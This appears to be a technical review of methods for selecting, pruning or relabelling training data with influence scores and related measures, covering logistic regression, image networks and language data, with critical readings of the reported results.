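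Unweighted selection can beat training on the full data when the model is wrong, because some examples can then add more noise than information. It can't do so when a generalised linear model such as logistic regression correctly describes the data, because every extra example then adds information. With one parameter, dropping a few examples helps if their ratio of gradient variance to curvature is more than twice the ratio for the data as a whole. Weighted subsampling can't beat training on the full data, at least with few parameters and a large sample, because its error never falls as the subset shrinks.

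### Hard examples or easy ones

Kolossov and colleagues tested these ideas on the task of detecting whether street images contained a car. They ran each image through a pretrained network to get 2,048 features, then fitted penalised logistic regressions to them. The pool contained 34,345 images. They trained the surrogates on as few as 1,472 separate images and held back validation and test sets.

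With a positive α, the test error stayed at or below the full-data level until the subset fell to about 40% of the pool. The improvement over training on the full data was largest without weights. Labelling 40% of the pool and the 1,472 surrogate images would take about 15,200 labels, or 44% of the number needed for the whole pool. Tuning the penalty on the validation set takes more labels, but a fixed setting (α = 0.5, a weak surrogate and no weights) did almost as well for large subsets and beat random selection for small ones.

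A better surrogate didn't lead to better selection. With the full pool, a surrogate trained on ten times as many images gave about the same test error, and when the pool contained only 3,434 images, the weakest surrogate worked best. A possible reason, based on the paper's theory, is that when the surrogate may be wrong, the safest selection treats the labels as more uncertain than the surrogate predicts, and a confident surrogate can rule out useful examples too early.

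When less than about 30% of the pool was selected, strongly favouring hard examples became harmful. An α of ½ did much better than an α of 2 or taking the hardest examples. Favouring easy examples was always worse than random selection in this experiment.

Selecting easy examples worked better in simulations with few examples per feature. With 6,870 examples and 3,000 features, a negative α broadly beat a positive one. With 34,345 examples and 932 features, a suitable α nearly matched the full-data error using 40% of the examples. Easy examples may work better when there are few examples per feature because a hard example's label is close to a coin flip, so it takes many hard examples to locate the boundary between the classes, while a few easy ones show its rough direction. Hard examples were more often the better choice when the simulated data didn't follow the logistic model. The number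 of examples per feature is therefore a useful first guide, but a developer should compare a few values of α on validation data.

### Removing a set that barely moves the parameters

When the data is already labeled, removing redundant examples saves only training time. Ranking examples one at a time can miss groups that could be removed together, because the effects of removing different examples can cancel out. For example, if two points lie equally far on opposite sides of a mean, deleting either one shifts the mean, but deleting both leaves it unchanged.

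*Dataset Pruning* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) estimates how removing each example would change the model's parameters. It adds these changes as vectors and searches for the largest set of examples whose total change has a length within a chosen limit. In a second version, the developer fixes the number of examples to remove and searches for the set with the smallest total change. Neither version uses validation examples, so the selection can't overfit them.

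The training gradients sum to zero at an exact minimum, so removing examples whose own gradients sum to zero leaves the old parameters as the minimum. For a convex model, this holds exactly for any number of removals, as long as the remaining examples determine a single minimum. A small but non-zero sum is less safe, because the loss on a few remaining examples may have too little curvature to keep the parameters near their old values. In the four-point problem, deleting 0, 1 and 2 is predicted to shift the mean by 1.5 but shifts it by 6. The first version also allows the useless solution of deleting the whole training set, which has a predicted effect of zero, so a developer who uses that version needs to cap the number of removals.

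Yang and colleagues bound the change in test loss from removing m of n training examples by a term proportional to the estimated parameter change, plus a remainder of order m/n². They ignore the remainder because it looks tiny, about 0.000008 when m is 20,000 and n is 50,000. But this estimate leaves out a constant factor that covers interactions among the removed examples and can grow in proportion to m. The remainder could then be of order (m/n)², or 0.16 in this case, so the guarantee is weaker than it appears.

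To make the search practical for image networks, the method computes the parameter changes only for the last layer. It then uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck. Removing 40% of CIFAR-10's training images lowered the test accuracy of a ResNet-50 network by 1.3 percentage points and nearly halved the time to converge. The method beat random pruning. It also beat ranking images by the size of their individual effects, by a margin that grew as more images were removed. Images chosen with a network of 1.25 million parameters also worked for networks with 12 and 26 million.

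A later comparison suggests a modest advantage over random pruning. *Partial Forward Blocking* (2025) tests a baseline called Dataset Pruning, apparently the same method, on a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, Dataset Pruning was 0.3 points more accurate than random pruning with 30% of the images removed and 0.6 points more accurate with 70% removed. On CIFAR-100, the advantage was 3.4 points at 30% but only 1.0 at 50%. Training on the full dataset gave higher accuracy in every case.

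### Small subsets for comparing models

A subset can be useful even if the final model will train on all the data. Developers often train many candidate models to choose an architecture or settings, and a small subset makes each trial faster. For this purpose, the candidates trained on the subset only need to rank in the same order as they would if trained on all the data.

Yang and colleagues chose among 720 image networks by training each on 1,000 selected images from CIFAR-10, or 2% of the training set. Training the networks took 113 minutes, compared with 3,029 minutes on all the data. The 113 minutes seem to exclude the time spent selecting the images, because the figure is the same for random selection. The architecture chosen with their subset reached 85.7% accuracy after training on the full data, close to the 85.9% for the one chosen with the full data. The architecture chosen with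 a random subset reached only 79.4%. Among the ten best candidates, the rankings on their subset and the full data had a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.21 for the random subset, though correlations based on only ten candidates are imprecise.

Raj and colleagues build a subset by adding examples instead of removing them. They fit a model to a small starting sample, estimate how much each remaining example would lower the validation loss, add the best ones, and refit. The estimates improve as the subset grows, so the selection doesn't rely on one poor initial fit. They warn that the procedure can quickly overfit a small validation set, because the validation loss guides every step. To counter this, they add random examples in some rounds, although they found this unnecessary on large data sets.

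In tests, the method lowered the error faster than random sampling on employee-access records, handwritten digits and Californian house prices. Examples chosen with a linear regression on Boston house prices also helped a model built from decision trees, for which influence functions aren't readily computable. The subsets were also used in Hyperband, a tuning method that tries many settings on little data and gives more data to the promising ones, and it found better settings for a random forest within the first few iterations. But the Boston data set has only 506 examples, and the iteration count excludes the time spent selecting data. Adding 1,000 examples one at a time requires 1,000 refits, so the method makes sense only if the candidate models take much longer to train than the model that selects the data.

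### Pruning language data with heuristic scores

Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023), in *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, removed about half of a language data set with little loss of accuracy. Their "influence scores" are heuristics, none of which estimates how removing an example would change the validation loss. For instance, one score counts how often the model forgets an example during training. Another, the variance of gradients, measures how much the slope of the model's output with respect to its input changes during training.

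Anand and colleagues first fine-tuned a small BERT language model on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. Only one of the five scores, the variance of gradients, beat random pruning without tuning. Removing the 45% of examples with the lowest variance gave an accuracy of 85.04%, compared with 85.52% for the full data. The score also beat random pruning when they deliberately corrupted some labels and removed a large share of the data. But it was no better than chance at finding the corrupted examples, so its advantage must have come from something other than finding them.

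They then applied the score to Japanese voice-assistant data. With 52% of the data removed, errors in recognising the topic of a request rose by 2.9%, compared with 6.0% for random pruning. These are relative increases, so an error rate of 10% would rise to 10.29% or 10.6%. Scaling the scores separately within each class worked better on SNLI, while scaling them across the whole set worked better on the voice data. Scaling within each class on the voice data nearly doubled the increase in topic errors.

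In an 11-day trial with users, a model trained on about half of the historical data had 1.2% fewer requests that it couldn't act on. Its overall rate of predicted defects did not change significantly, but the rate for less common requests rose by 0.56%. The trial shows that much of the data was redundant, but it doesn't show that the score was needed to remove it, because the trial didn't include a model trained on a random half of the data.

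### Does selection beat random pruning?

Random pruning is a strong baseline in recent comparisons. *UNSEEN* (2025) reports results for nine pruning methods on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million images. With 30% of the images removed, five of the nine methods beat random pruning, by at most 0.8 points. With 50% removed, only one did, by 0.11 points. With 70% removed, all nine did worse than random pruning, by 1.9 to 25 points. These methods mostly score examples by difficulty, and the results match Kolossov and colleagues' finding that favouring hard examples too strongly fails for small subsets.

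Judging each candidate against the examples already chosen may work better for small subsets. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) add examples one at a time according to how much each reduces the model's uncertainty about a prediction. A near-duplicate of a chosen example therefore counts for less. They report that the method was competitive when they retrained models on the chosen subsets.

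On language tasks, the results depend on the method. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) found that random selection often beat pruning methods used outside the setting they were designed for. Gradient-based methods were competitive on most tasks, though self-influence, which measures an example's effect on its own loss, needed more than 30% of the data. LESS, which compares training and validation gradients, had trouble with unbalanced classes. On a hate-speech task, without a constraint on class proportions, it selected very few hateful examples until the subset reached 90% of the data.

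These comparisons fix the size of the subset and ignore the time spent choosing it. Liu and Han (2026) added selection time to training time and compared methods at the same total time in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* They tested 11 selectors, none based on the influence formula, at eight time budgets on each of two image data sets. Random sampling or ordinary training on the full data set performed best at all 16 budgets, even though every method could use its best combination of subset size and training length.

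On ImageNet-1K, with about 18 GPU-hours in total, training on all the data for fewer epochs reached 66.2% accuracy. A class-balanced random subset reached 65.8%, and Herding, which picks examples that match the average features of each class, reached 64.1% after spending 5.45 hours on selection. Between 95% and 99% of the selection time was spent scanning the full data set, so choosing a smaller subset barely reduces that time. Influence scores have the same problem because they require a trained model and a gradient for every example.

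Reusing a subset spreads the selection time over many training runs, but that helps only if the subset is good enough. Setting Herding's selection time to zero changed none of the 16 winners. The benchmark provides less evidence about saving labels, because its learned selectors train on the labels of the full data set before choosing a subset.

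## Results for logistic regression and other convex models

Influence scores should work best on convex models such as logistic regression, because training reaches a single minimum of the loss and the scores predict the effects of removing examples fairly well. But removing harmful examples from clean data has usually changed these models' performance very little. The large gains come from mislabeled data or from models that performed poorly to begin with.

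### Fourteen data sets with 5% removed

Wang and colleagues ran the widest comparison, on 14 data sets ranging from 683 medical records to about 100 million queries from a company's recommender system. For the public data sets, they set aside a random 30% of the training data for validation. They fitted a penalised logistic regression to the rest, used each selection rule to keep 95% of the training examples, and retrained. They repeated the sampling ten times and averaged the log loss on a separate test set. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

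The table shows the test log loss, where lower is better. For the three image sets (CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN), the models used only two classes, and therefore fewer examples than the table lists.

| Data set | Examples | Full data | Worst 5% removed | Linear sampling | Sigmoid sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 683 | 0.0914 | 0.0785 | 0.0873 | 0.0803 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.5170 | 0.5083 | 0.5127 | 0.5068 |
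| News20 | 19,954 | 0.5130 | 0.5072 | 0.5100 | 0.5075 |
| Adult | 32,561 | 0.3383 | 0.3538 | 0.3384 | 0.3382 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.6847 | 0.6851 | 0.6822 | 0.6819 |
| MNIST | 70,000 | 0.0245 | 0.0223 | 0.0245 | 0.0231 |
| real-sim | 72,309 | 0.2606 | 0.2605 | 0.2607 | 0.2609 |
| SVHN | 99,289 | 0.6129 | 0.6328 | 0.6122 | 0.6128 |
| skin-nonskin | 245,057 | 0.3527 | 0.4830 | 0.3713 | 0.3527 |
| Criteo (1%) | 456,674 | 0.4763 | 0.4786 | 0.4755 | 0.4756 |
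| Covertype | 581,012 | 0.6936 | 0.7745 | 0.6872 | 0.6876 |
| Avazu-app | 14,596,137 | 0.3449 | 0.3576 | 0.3446 | 0.3446 |
| Avazu-site | 25,832,830 | 0.4499 | 0.5736 | 0.4490 | 0.4486 |
| Company | about 100 million | 0.1955 | 0.1964 | 0.1952 | 0.1953 |

Sigmoid sampling beat the full-data model on 12 data sets, tied on skin-nonskin and did slightly worse on real-sim. The median reduction in log loss was only about 0.2%, and the reduction exceeded 1% on four data sets. Linear sampling beat the full-data model on ten data sets, and weighted subsampling did so on two.

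The ten repetitions all drew from the same training set, so the averages don't show how much the results would change with a different split. The gains of 0.0001 on Adult and SVHN could easily disappear. Even the 12% gain on breast cancer is uncertain because the data set is small. If the test set contained a fifth of the patients, raising the probability of the correct answer from 5% to 23% for a single patient would produce the whole gain. Wang and colleagues also list five values for the steepness of sigmoid sampling without explaining how they chose among them.

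### Where removal failed

The "worst 5% removed" column is Wang and colleagues' version of zero-threshold removal. In practice they trimmed with a 5% budget, so the table doesn't show how well the original rule works. They also kept the ratio of the two classes the same under every selection rule.

Trimming beat the full-data model on five data sets and did worse on nine. It raised the log loss by 37% on skin-nonskin, 27% on Avazu-site and 12% on Covertype. When Wang and colleagues compared validation and test losses, they found that the trimmed models did very well on the validation set but failed on the test set, as one would expect from selection overfitting.

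A model's log loss can rise without the model making more wrong predictions. Suppose 10% of the users in some group click on an advert. A model that predicts 10% for each of them has an expected log loss of 0.325, while one that predicts 2% has a log loss of 0.409, or 26% more. Both models predict "no click" for everyone, so they are right 90% of the time. The failures on the click data could therefore come partly from overconfident probabilities.

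Covertype is unusual because the full-data model did no better than guessing. Its log loss was 0.6936, slightly worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50% for every example. Sigmoid sampling reached 0.6876, but the model it improved on had learned almost nothing useful for the test set.

The failure on Covertype also didn't recur in a later experiment. Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, tested the same methods on ten of the data sets and tuned each method on validation data. Their version of zero-threshold removal, which they describe as dropping every harmful example, reached a log loss of 0.6843 on Covertype. It beat the full-data model on seven data sets, tied on one and lost on two. But they left out skin-nonskin and Avazu-site, where trimming had failed worst.

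### Gains with flipped labels

Wang and colleagues also flipped 40% of the training labels and measured accuracy instead of log loss, and their sampling methods gained a larger advantage over the model trained on all the data. Chhabra and colleagues tested training data that arrived in ten batches, each with a third of its labels wrong. Trimming 10% of each batch improved the test accuracy of logistic regressions and linear support vector machines (another kind of convex classifier) on three of four data sets.

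Kong and colleagues went further and flipped the labels of harmful examples instead of removing them. Removing an example removes its pull on the parameters, while flipping its label also adds a pull in the opposite direction. If the model gives the original label a probability of p, the predicted effect of flipping it is 1/(1 − p) times the effect of removing the example, which is twice the effect when p is 0.5 and ten times when p is 0.9. The prediction is first-order, so such a large step can overshoot.

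The test used images of two handwritten digits, with 11,684 training examples. The table compares the test log loss of the full-data model with the best result from three relabelling thresholds. The second column gives the log loss of an ideal model that separates the two digits perfectly but has learned the error rate of the noisy labels. If a share τ of the labels is flipped, that model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 − τ, so its log loss is −ln(1 − τ).

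| Labels flipped | −ln(1 − τ) | Full-data model | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.0245 | 0.0207 |
| 20% | 0.223 | 0.2567 | 0.0315 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.6942 | 0.0410 |
| 80% | 1.609 | 1.5975 | 0.0405 |

The full-data results are close to the formula, so most of the extra log loss comes from the probabilities the model learned from noisy labels. With 20% of the labels flipped, the model could still classify nearly every image correctly, because it would give the correct class a probability of about 0.8, which is above the cutoff of 0.5. Relabelling cuts the log loss by 88% in this case, but the gain in accuracy may be much smaller.

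When half the labels are flipped at random, the training labels contain no information about the digits. The good result after relabelling therefore depends on the clean labels in the validation set. Kong and colleagues don't compare against a model trained on the validation examples alone, which would be a useful baseline.

Relabelling can also make the model worse when the labels are already correct. With no flipped labels, relabelling 71 training examples lowered the test log loss slightly, but relabelling 530 raised it from 0.0245 to 0.0903.

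Kong and colleagues then flipped 40% of the labels and varied the number of validation examples. The model trained on all the data had a test log loss of 0.5219 and a validation log loss of about 0.53.

| Validation examples | Sampling: validation loss | Sampling: test loss | Relabelling: validation loss | Relabelling: test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2388 | 0.4928 | 0.0679 | 0.3430 |
| 200 | 0.2269 | 0.3873 | 0.0583 | 0.2080 |
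| 500 | 0.2417 | 0.2783 | 0.0494 | 0.1396 |
| 1,000 | 0.2331 | 0.2409 | 0.0514 | 0.0847 |

With 100 validation examples, sampling more than halved the validation loss but lowered the test loss by only 6%. With 1,000, it lowered the test loss by 54%. The validation loss was nearly the same in both cases, so a developer who looked only at it couldn't have told them apart. These images have 784 pixels, and a model with one parameter per pixel can easily overfit 100 examples.

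Finding wrong labels in simple data may not require the Hessian. In *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026) flipped 10 of 150 labels in an artificial data set and fitted a logistic regression. Influence scores and gradient similarity, which does not use the Hessian, ranked the examples in almost the same order, and both marked the mislabelled ones as harmful.

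### Accuracy, fairness and robustness

Chhabra and colleagues trimmed up to 5% of each of four training sets without adding errors to them. The tasks were to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Adult), whether a bank's client will subscribe to a term deposit (Bank), whether a person in a photograph is smiling (CelebA), and whether a comment is toxic (Jigsaw Toxicity). The training sets had 18,000 to 62,497 examples, and each task had separate validation and test sets. Trimming hardly changed the test accuracy of logistic regression on three tasks, but raised it by 10% on Bank.

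Chhabra and colleagues suggest that the models on the other three tasks were already close to their best possible accuracy. A rough calculation supports this, since a correctly specified model with d parameters and n training examples has an expected excess loss of about d/(2n). For Adult, with 102 features and 30,162 training examples, this is 0.0017, or about 0.5% of the log loss that Wang and colleagues measured on a similar version of the data. If the training and test data come from the same source, even perfect selection could lower the expected log loss by only about this much. By contrast, flipping 40% of the labels raised the digit classifier's log loss by about 0.5. There can be a little more room to improve accuracy, because the parameters with the lowest log loss aren't always the most accurate.

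The result on Bank probably depends more on the starting model than on the data. In a later experiment with a smaller sample of the same data, the untrimmed model was 78.36% accurate. About one client in eight subscribes, so always predicting "no" would be about 87% accurate. A gain of ten points would raise such a model to about the same accuracy.

Trimming improved fairness and robustness more than accuracy. Chhabra and colleagues measured fairness by the gap between the average predictions for two groups, such as men and women. They replaced the validation gradient in the influence formula with the gradient of this gap. The training objective does not include the gap, so the fitted parameters can be far from the values that would minimise it, and removing a few examples can reduce it substantially.

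Some attacks add training examples to make a classifier less fair. After the stronger of two such attacks, trimming reduced the fairness gap from 0.268 to 0.005 on a credit data set, from 0.168 to 0.048 on criminal records and from 0.501 to 0.142 on drug-use data. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on the credit data and 0.8 on the drug-use data, and rose by 0.2 on the criminal records. After the weaker attack, trimming lowered accuracy on the drug-use data by 4.1 points.

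The robustness results show only that trimming can help against an attack designed for the untrimmed model. Chhabra and colleagues' attack moves each example straight across the model's decision boundary. If the model's output for an example is z, where the sign determines the predicted class, the output after the move is (1 − γ)z, with γ greater than 1. This reverses every prediction of any linear model, so trimming cannot protect a model from an attack designed for it. On artificial data, removing 10 of 150 training points raised accuracy on attacked validation points from 0.01 to 0.42, because trimming moved the boundary while the attack still targeted the old one.

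### A different influence measure

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Prediction Performance through Influence Measure*, measure the effect of slightly changing an example's features rather than its weight. They calculate how strongly the change would affect the validation loss, square the result, and scale it by how much the same change alters the model's prediction for that example. They then remove the examples with the highest values. Rescaling a feature, for instance from metres to centimetres, doesn't affect the measure.

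Because of the squaring, the measure is never negative and can't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones. Yu and colleagues argue that an example with so much influence is dangerous to keep because it might contain an error. For logistic regression, the examples removed first are likely to be those that the model gets confidently wrong, because the measure is roughly proportional to (1 − p)/p when the model gives an example's label a very low probability p. This factor is 99 when p is 1% and only 1 when p is 50%. Dropping the examples with the highest training loss might have much the same effect without requiring a validation set, but the paper doesn't test this.

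Yu and colleagues first compared their measure with ordinary influence scores on artificial data with two well-separated classes, using 150 training examples and 30 random seeds. These are the average test accuracies:

| Examples removed | Yu and colleagues' measure | Ordinary influence scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.22% | 95.77% |
| 10 | 96.20% | 94.84% |
| 20 | 96.23% | 93.36% |

Removing more examples did increasing harm with ordinary scores but made almost no difference with the new measure. In some of these data sets, the removals based on ordinary scores all came from one class. This is a reasonable way to move a boundary that is slightly off, though Yu and colleagues see it as a basic flaw. The problem is that removal continues after the boundary has reached the right place. Keeping the class ratio fixed, as Wang and colleagues did, limits this problem.

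They then used the same four real data sets as Chhabra and colleagues, but cut each training set to 5,000 examples because trimming had little effect at full size. This fits the calculation above, in which the possible gain on Adult is about six times as large with 5,000 examples as with 30,162. Removing up to 200 examples with the new measure gave the highest accuracy on all four data sets and raised accuracy on Bank by more than 10%. Ordinary influence scores helped on Adult and Bank, lowered accuracy on CelebA, and did no better than random removal on Jigsaw Toxicity.

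Yu and colleagues give the sizes of the training and test sets for this experiment but don't explain where the validation examples came from. They do explain this for a second experiment, in which they divided the training set into ten parts, used each part in turn for validation, and kept the test set fixed. Their measure again beat ordinary influence scores on the three data sets they tried, Adult, Bank and CelebA.

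They also tested Data Shapley, which values an example by its average contribution to many different subsets and therefore requires retraining many times. It took about 860 times as long as their measure. It was slightly better than random removal on Bank and worse on Adult.

### Distribution shift and small data sets

There is much less evidence that selection helps with distribution shift than with wrong labels. Wang and colleagues present selection as a remedy for differences between training and test data, but for the public data sets they drew the validation examples from the training data, so the scores contained no information about how the test data differed. Their company data are a better test, because they trained on seven days of queries, validated on one day and tested on another. Sigmoid sampling lowered the log loss on the company data by only 0.1%.

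Chhabra and colleagues tested larger shifts by training on income data from California in 2014 and testing on data from California in 2018 and Michigan in 2014 and 2018. Removing 600 of the 18,000 training examples made the predictions much fairer. It also made several methods designed for fairness more accurate, but it didn't consistently improve the accuracy of ordinary logistic regression. Their scores measured influence on fairness, so the experiment doesn't show what selecting for accuracy would have achieved.

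Small data sets leave more room for improvement, but their results are noisier. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, sigmoid sampling lowered the log loss by 12% and 2% on the two smallest data sets, and by less than 1% on each of the six largest.

A student project by Yang, Pani and Zhang (2025), *How to Achieve Higher Accuracy with Less Training Points?*, shows that gains can shrink on new data. They started with a logistic regression trained on 4,152 film reviews and used influence estimates to choose from another 2,768. Adding all the extra reviews gave an accuracy of 0.623 on the validation set and 0.627 on the test set. Adding only the best 10% gave 0.650 and 0.630, an advantage of 2.7 percentage points on the validation set but only 0.3 on the test set. Selecting 60% of the extra reviews gave 0.644 on the test set, but this was the best test result among six selection methods, so it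 probably overstates the gain.

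## Results for image networks

The best-known gains from removing harmful images come from a 2018 experiment that lacked the controls needed to show what caused them. More careful experiments since then have found large gains when many training labels are wrong and almost none when the labels are clean.

### Two-round training

Wang, Huan and Li trained each network twice, first to score the training images and then from scratch without the images that zero-threshold removal drops. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, they used 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The table lists validation errors for ImageNet and test errors for the other datasets.

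| Network | Data set | Images dropped | Error with full data | Error after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN | CIFAR-10 | 1,365 | 7.25% | 5.09% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 1,220 | 6.41% | 4.53% |
| DenseNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 1,076 | 5.24% | 3.62% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 1,283 | 27.22% | 24.98% |
| DenseNet-40 | CIFAR-100 | 1,149 | 24.42% | 22.51% |
| ResNet-152 | SVHN | 24,261 | 2.01% | 1.64% |
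| DenseNet-40 | SVHN | 19,433 | 1.79% | 1.47% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 14,655 | 27.88% | 24.26% |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 13,142 | 25.03% | 21.97% |

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 made 188 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test images when trained without 2.7% of the training images, a large improvement for such a small removal. A 5% error rate measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so the 1.88-point difference is too large to come from chance in the choice of test images. But it could come from a difference in how the two networks were trained.

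The full-data errors come from earlier papers. Wang, Huan and Li followed the published settings closely, but they don't report the error of a full-data model trained with their own code. Their first-round networks can't serve as that baseline, because on CIFAR they used data augmentation (random flips and shifts of the images) only in the second round. They say that training for longer didn't improve on the published results, so longer training is unlikely to explain the lower errors. They give one error per network, with no spread between runs, and they didn't try removing the same number of images at random.

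The number of dropped images is also odd. If ResNet-110's scores summed to zero, as they would at an exact minimum, the 1,220 positive scores would have to average about 36 times the magnitude of the rest. Either a few images dominated the scores, or the network wasn't at a minimum and zero wasn't a meaningful threshold.

A further problem with the ImageNet result is that Wang, Huan and Li never say which images guided the removal. They recommend holding out training images when a data set has no validation set, but ImageNet has one, with 50,000 images. If they followed their own advice, they used the same validation images to choose which training images to remove and to measure the error. Some of the 3.62-point gain for ResNet-18 could then come from overfitting the selection to those validation images.

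When the method was also applied to a network that removes noise from photographs, the average quality of 12 restored images rose from 30.436 to 30.475 decibels. Ten images improved slightly and two got slightly worse.

### Dropping images without scoring them

Seven years later, in *Progressive Data Dropout*, M S, Hao and colleagues (2025) still called dropping training examples "relatively unexplored". Their main experiments test an approach that uses no influence estimates and drops images only temporarily, and don't rerun the 2018 method. One version of the approach skips images that the network already classifies with enough confidence. A second skips the same number of images in each epoch but chooses them at random. Both return to the full training set for the last epoch.

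Random skipping usually gave higher accuracy than skipping the easy images. It raised the accuracy of a MobileNet-V2 network on CIFAR-100 from 61.25% to 66.07%, the headline gain of 4.82 percentage points. Skipping the easy images gave only 62.85%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.04% to 79.18% with random skipping and to 76.21% when it skipped the easy images.

Shorter training doesn't explain the gains. On CIFAR-100, an EfficientNet-B0 trained with random skipping reached 71.01% after the same number of updates as 35 ordinary epochs. The same network trained on all the data reached 63.52% after 35 epochs and 66.32% after 200. Random skipping saves less computation than it appears to, though, because it copies its schedule from an earlier run that skipped easy images.

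Weak baselines probably explain part of the gain. M S and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 59.81% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when trained on the full data, while the ResNet-50 in Feldman and Zhang's *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) reached 76.06%. When M S and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, random skipping added only 0.6 to 3.0 points. Accuracy also drifted back towards the baseline if they trained on the full data for more than one epoch at the end, which suggests that skipping images mainly reduced overfitting.

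Permanently removing 3% of the images is a much milder change, so these results don't explain the gains from 2018. But they show that accuracy can change by several points for reasons unrelated to which images are removed. A selection experiment therefore needs a random control with the same schedule.

### Mislabelled images

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, ran the controls that the 2018 experiment lacked, though with a different score. Their method reduces each image's gradient to a pattern that shows which parameters the image would change most, ignoring the gradient's size. It flags an image if the pattern fits better after relabelling the image as the most similar other class. They retrained with the same settings and random seed, repeated everything five times, and compared the results with those from removing the same number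 of images at random.

With clean labels, the method flagged at most 1.2% of the training images, and dropping them changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points. In 22 settings with wrong labels, dropping the flagged images raised accuracy by 11.6 points on average, while random removal changed it by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. The biggest gains, 28 to 47 points, came when 60% of the labels were wrong. The method looks for wrong labels, so it can't show whether a correctly labelled image harms a network. Even so, the clean-label result makes it harder to believe, without a matched baseline, that dropping 2.7% of CIFAR-10 raises accuracy by nearly two points.

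Li and colleagues also show why scores from a finished network can fail. Once a network has fitted a wrong label, the image's loss and gradient are small, and so is its self-influence (its effect on its own loss). On the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10, 40% of which are wrong, self-influence after 40 epochs ranked a random wrong label above a random correct one only 75% of the time. The figure was 96% for their own score and 93% for TracIn, which used several checkpoints. It was 98% for the plain training loss measured after two epochs, before the network had fitted the wrong labels. Saving an early checkpoint can therefore help developers find wrong labels.

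Tan and colleagues found a similar advantage for methods that follow the course of training. They changed 20% of the labels in three image data sets, trained a ResNet on each, and counted the wrong labels among the 20% of images that each method ranked as most suspicious.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Training loss | 28.7% | 21.2% | 19.5% |
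| Koh and Liang's influence formula | 42.2% | 21.1% | 19.1% |
| TracIn | 79.5% | 76.3% | 46.4% |
| Diff-In, effect on validation loss | 84.3% | 87.9% | 47.2% |
| Diff-In, effect on the image's own loss | 91.4% | 88.2% | 53.6% |

On the two larger data sets, the influence formula did no better than chance. Diff-In did best when it measured each image's effect on its own loss, which doesn't require a validation set. Dropping the images it flagged on CIFAR-100 would reduce the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 2%. On ImageNet the share would fall only to about 12%, and nearly half of the dropped images would have correct labels.

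These are detection rates. How much accuracy improves after removing wrong labels depends on how much those labels lowered it. In a separate experiment, Tan and colleagues retrained after removing every wrong label. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 74.1% on CIFAR-100, from 39.7% to 45.7% on Tiny-ImageNet and from 61.3% to 72.9% on ImageNet. These gains are a rough upper limit on what any detection method could achieve by dropping images from these data sets.

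*Attributing Data for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) studies networks trained to find flat regions of the loss. It reports that removing harmful images from a noisy version of CIFAR-10 raised accuracy by about six points at a removal rate of 25%. Under random removal, accuracy fluctuated, first falling and then rising as more images were removed, so small differences in this experiment mean little.

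Detecting mislabelled points more accurately doesn't guarantee a better model. In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network on 250 artificial points, 20 of them mislabelled. Influence scores computed with the exact Hessian sorted the points into mislabelled and correct with 90% accuracy, which is worse than the 92% from flagging nothing. Flagging the points with the largest gradients was 98% accurate, but retraining without them lowered the test accuracy from 90% to 87%. Flagging points with unusual gradients was 96% accurate, and retraining without those raised the test accuracy to 96%. The test set had only 100 points, so the drop to 87% represents three more mistakes.

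### Keeping a small subset

Influence scores are less useful for choosing a small set of good images. Tan and colleagues kept the images that Diff-In and other methods rated most helpful, retrained on them, and measured accuracy. Models trained on all the images reached 78.1% on CIFAR-100 and 76.4% on ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 20% kept | 50% kept | 80% kept | ImageNet, 20% kept | 50% kept | 80% kept |
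|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.2 | 64.3 | 74.1 | 61.6 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| Koh and Liang's influence formula | 26.4 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 25.6 | 49.9 | 68.1 |
| TracIn | 50.4 | 63.9 | 72.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 73.6 |
| Diff-In | 52.0 | 65.7 | 75.3 | 61.7 | 69.8 | 75.5 |

Diff-In beat random choice by 0.1 to 2.6 points, and no subset matched the full data. The influence formula did far worse than random choice, trailing it by 36 points on ImageNet. This means that the formula consistently picked unrepresentative images, since a ranking based on pure noise would do about as well as random choice. Weak signal may still be one reason for the poor result, because Tan and colleagues measured each image's effect on the training loss, which is flat at a minimum.

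Selection helped more when Tan and colleagues trained a model to match images with text, using 12 million image–caption pairs from the web. They tested how accurately the model classified images without further training. Accuracy was 37.2% with all the pairs. With 60% of them, it was 36.2% using Diff-In's selection and 29.0% using a random one. A simpler rule, keeping the pairs whose captions best matched their images according to an existing model, achieved much of this gain, with 34.1% accuracy.

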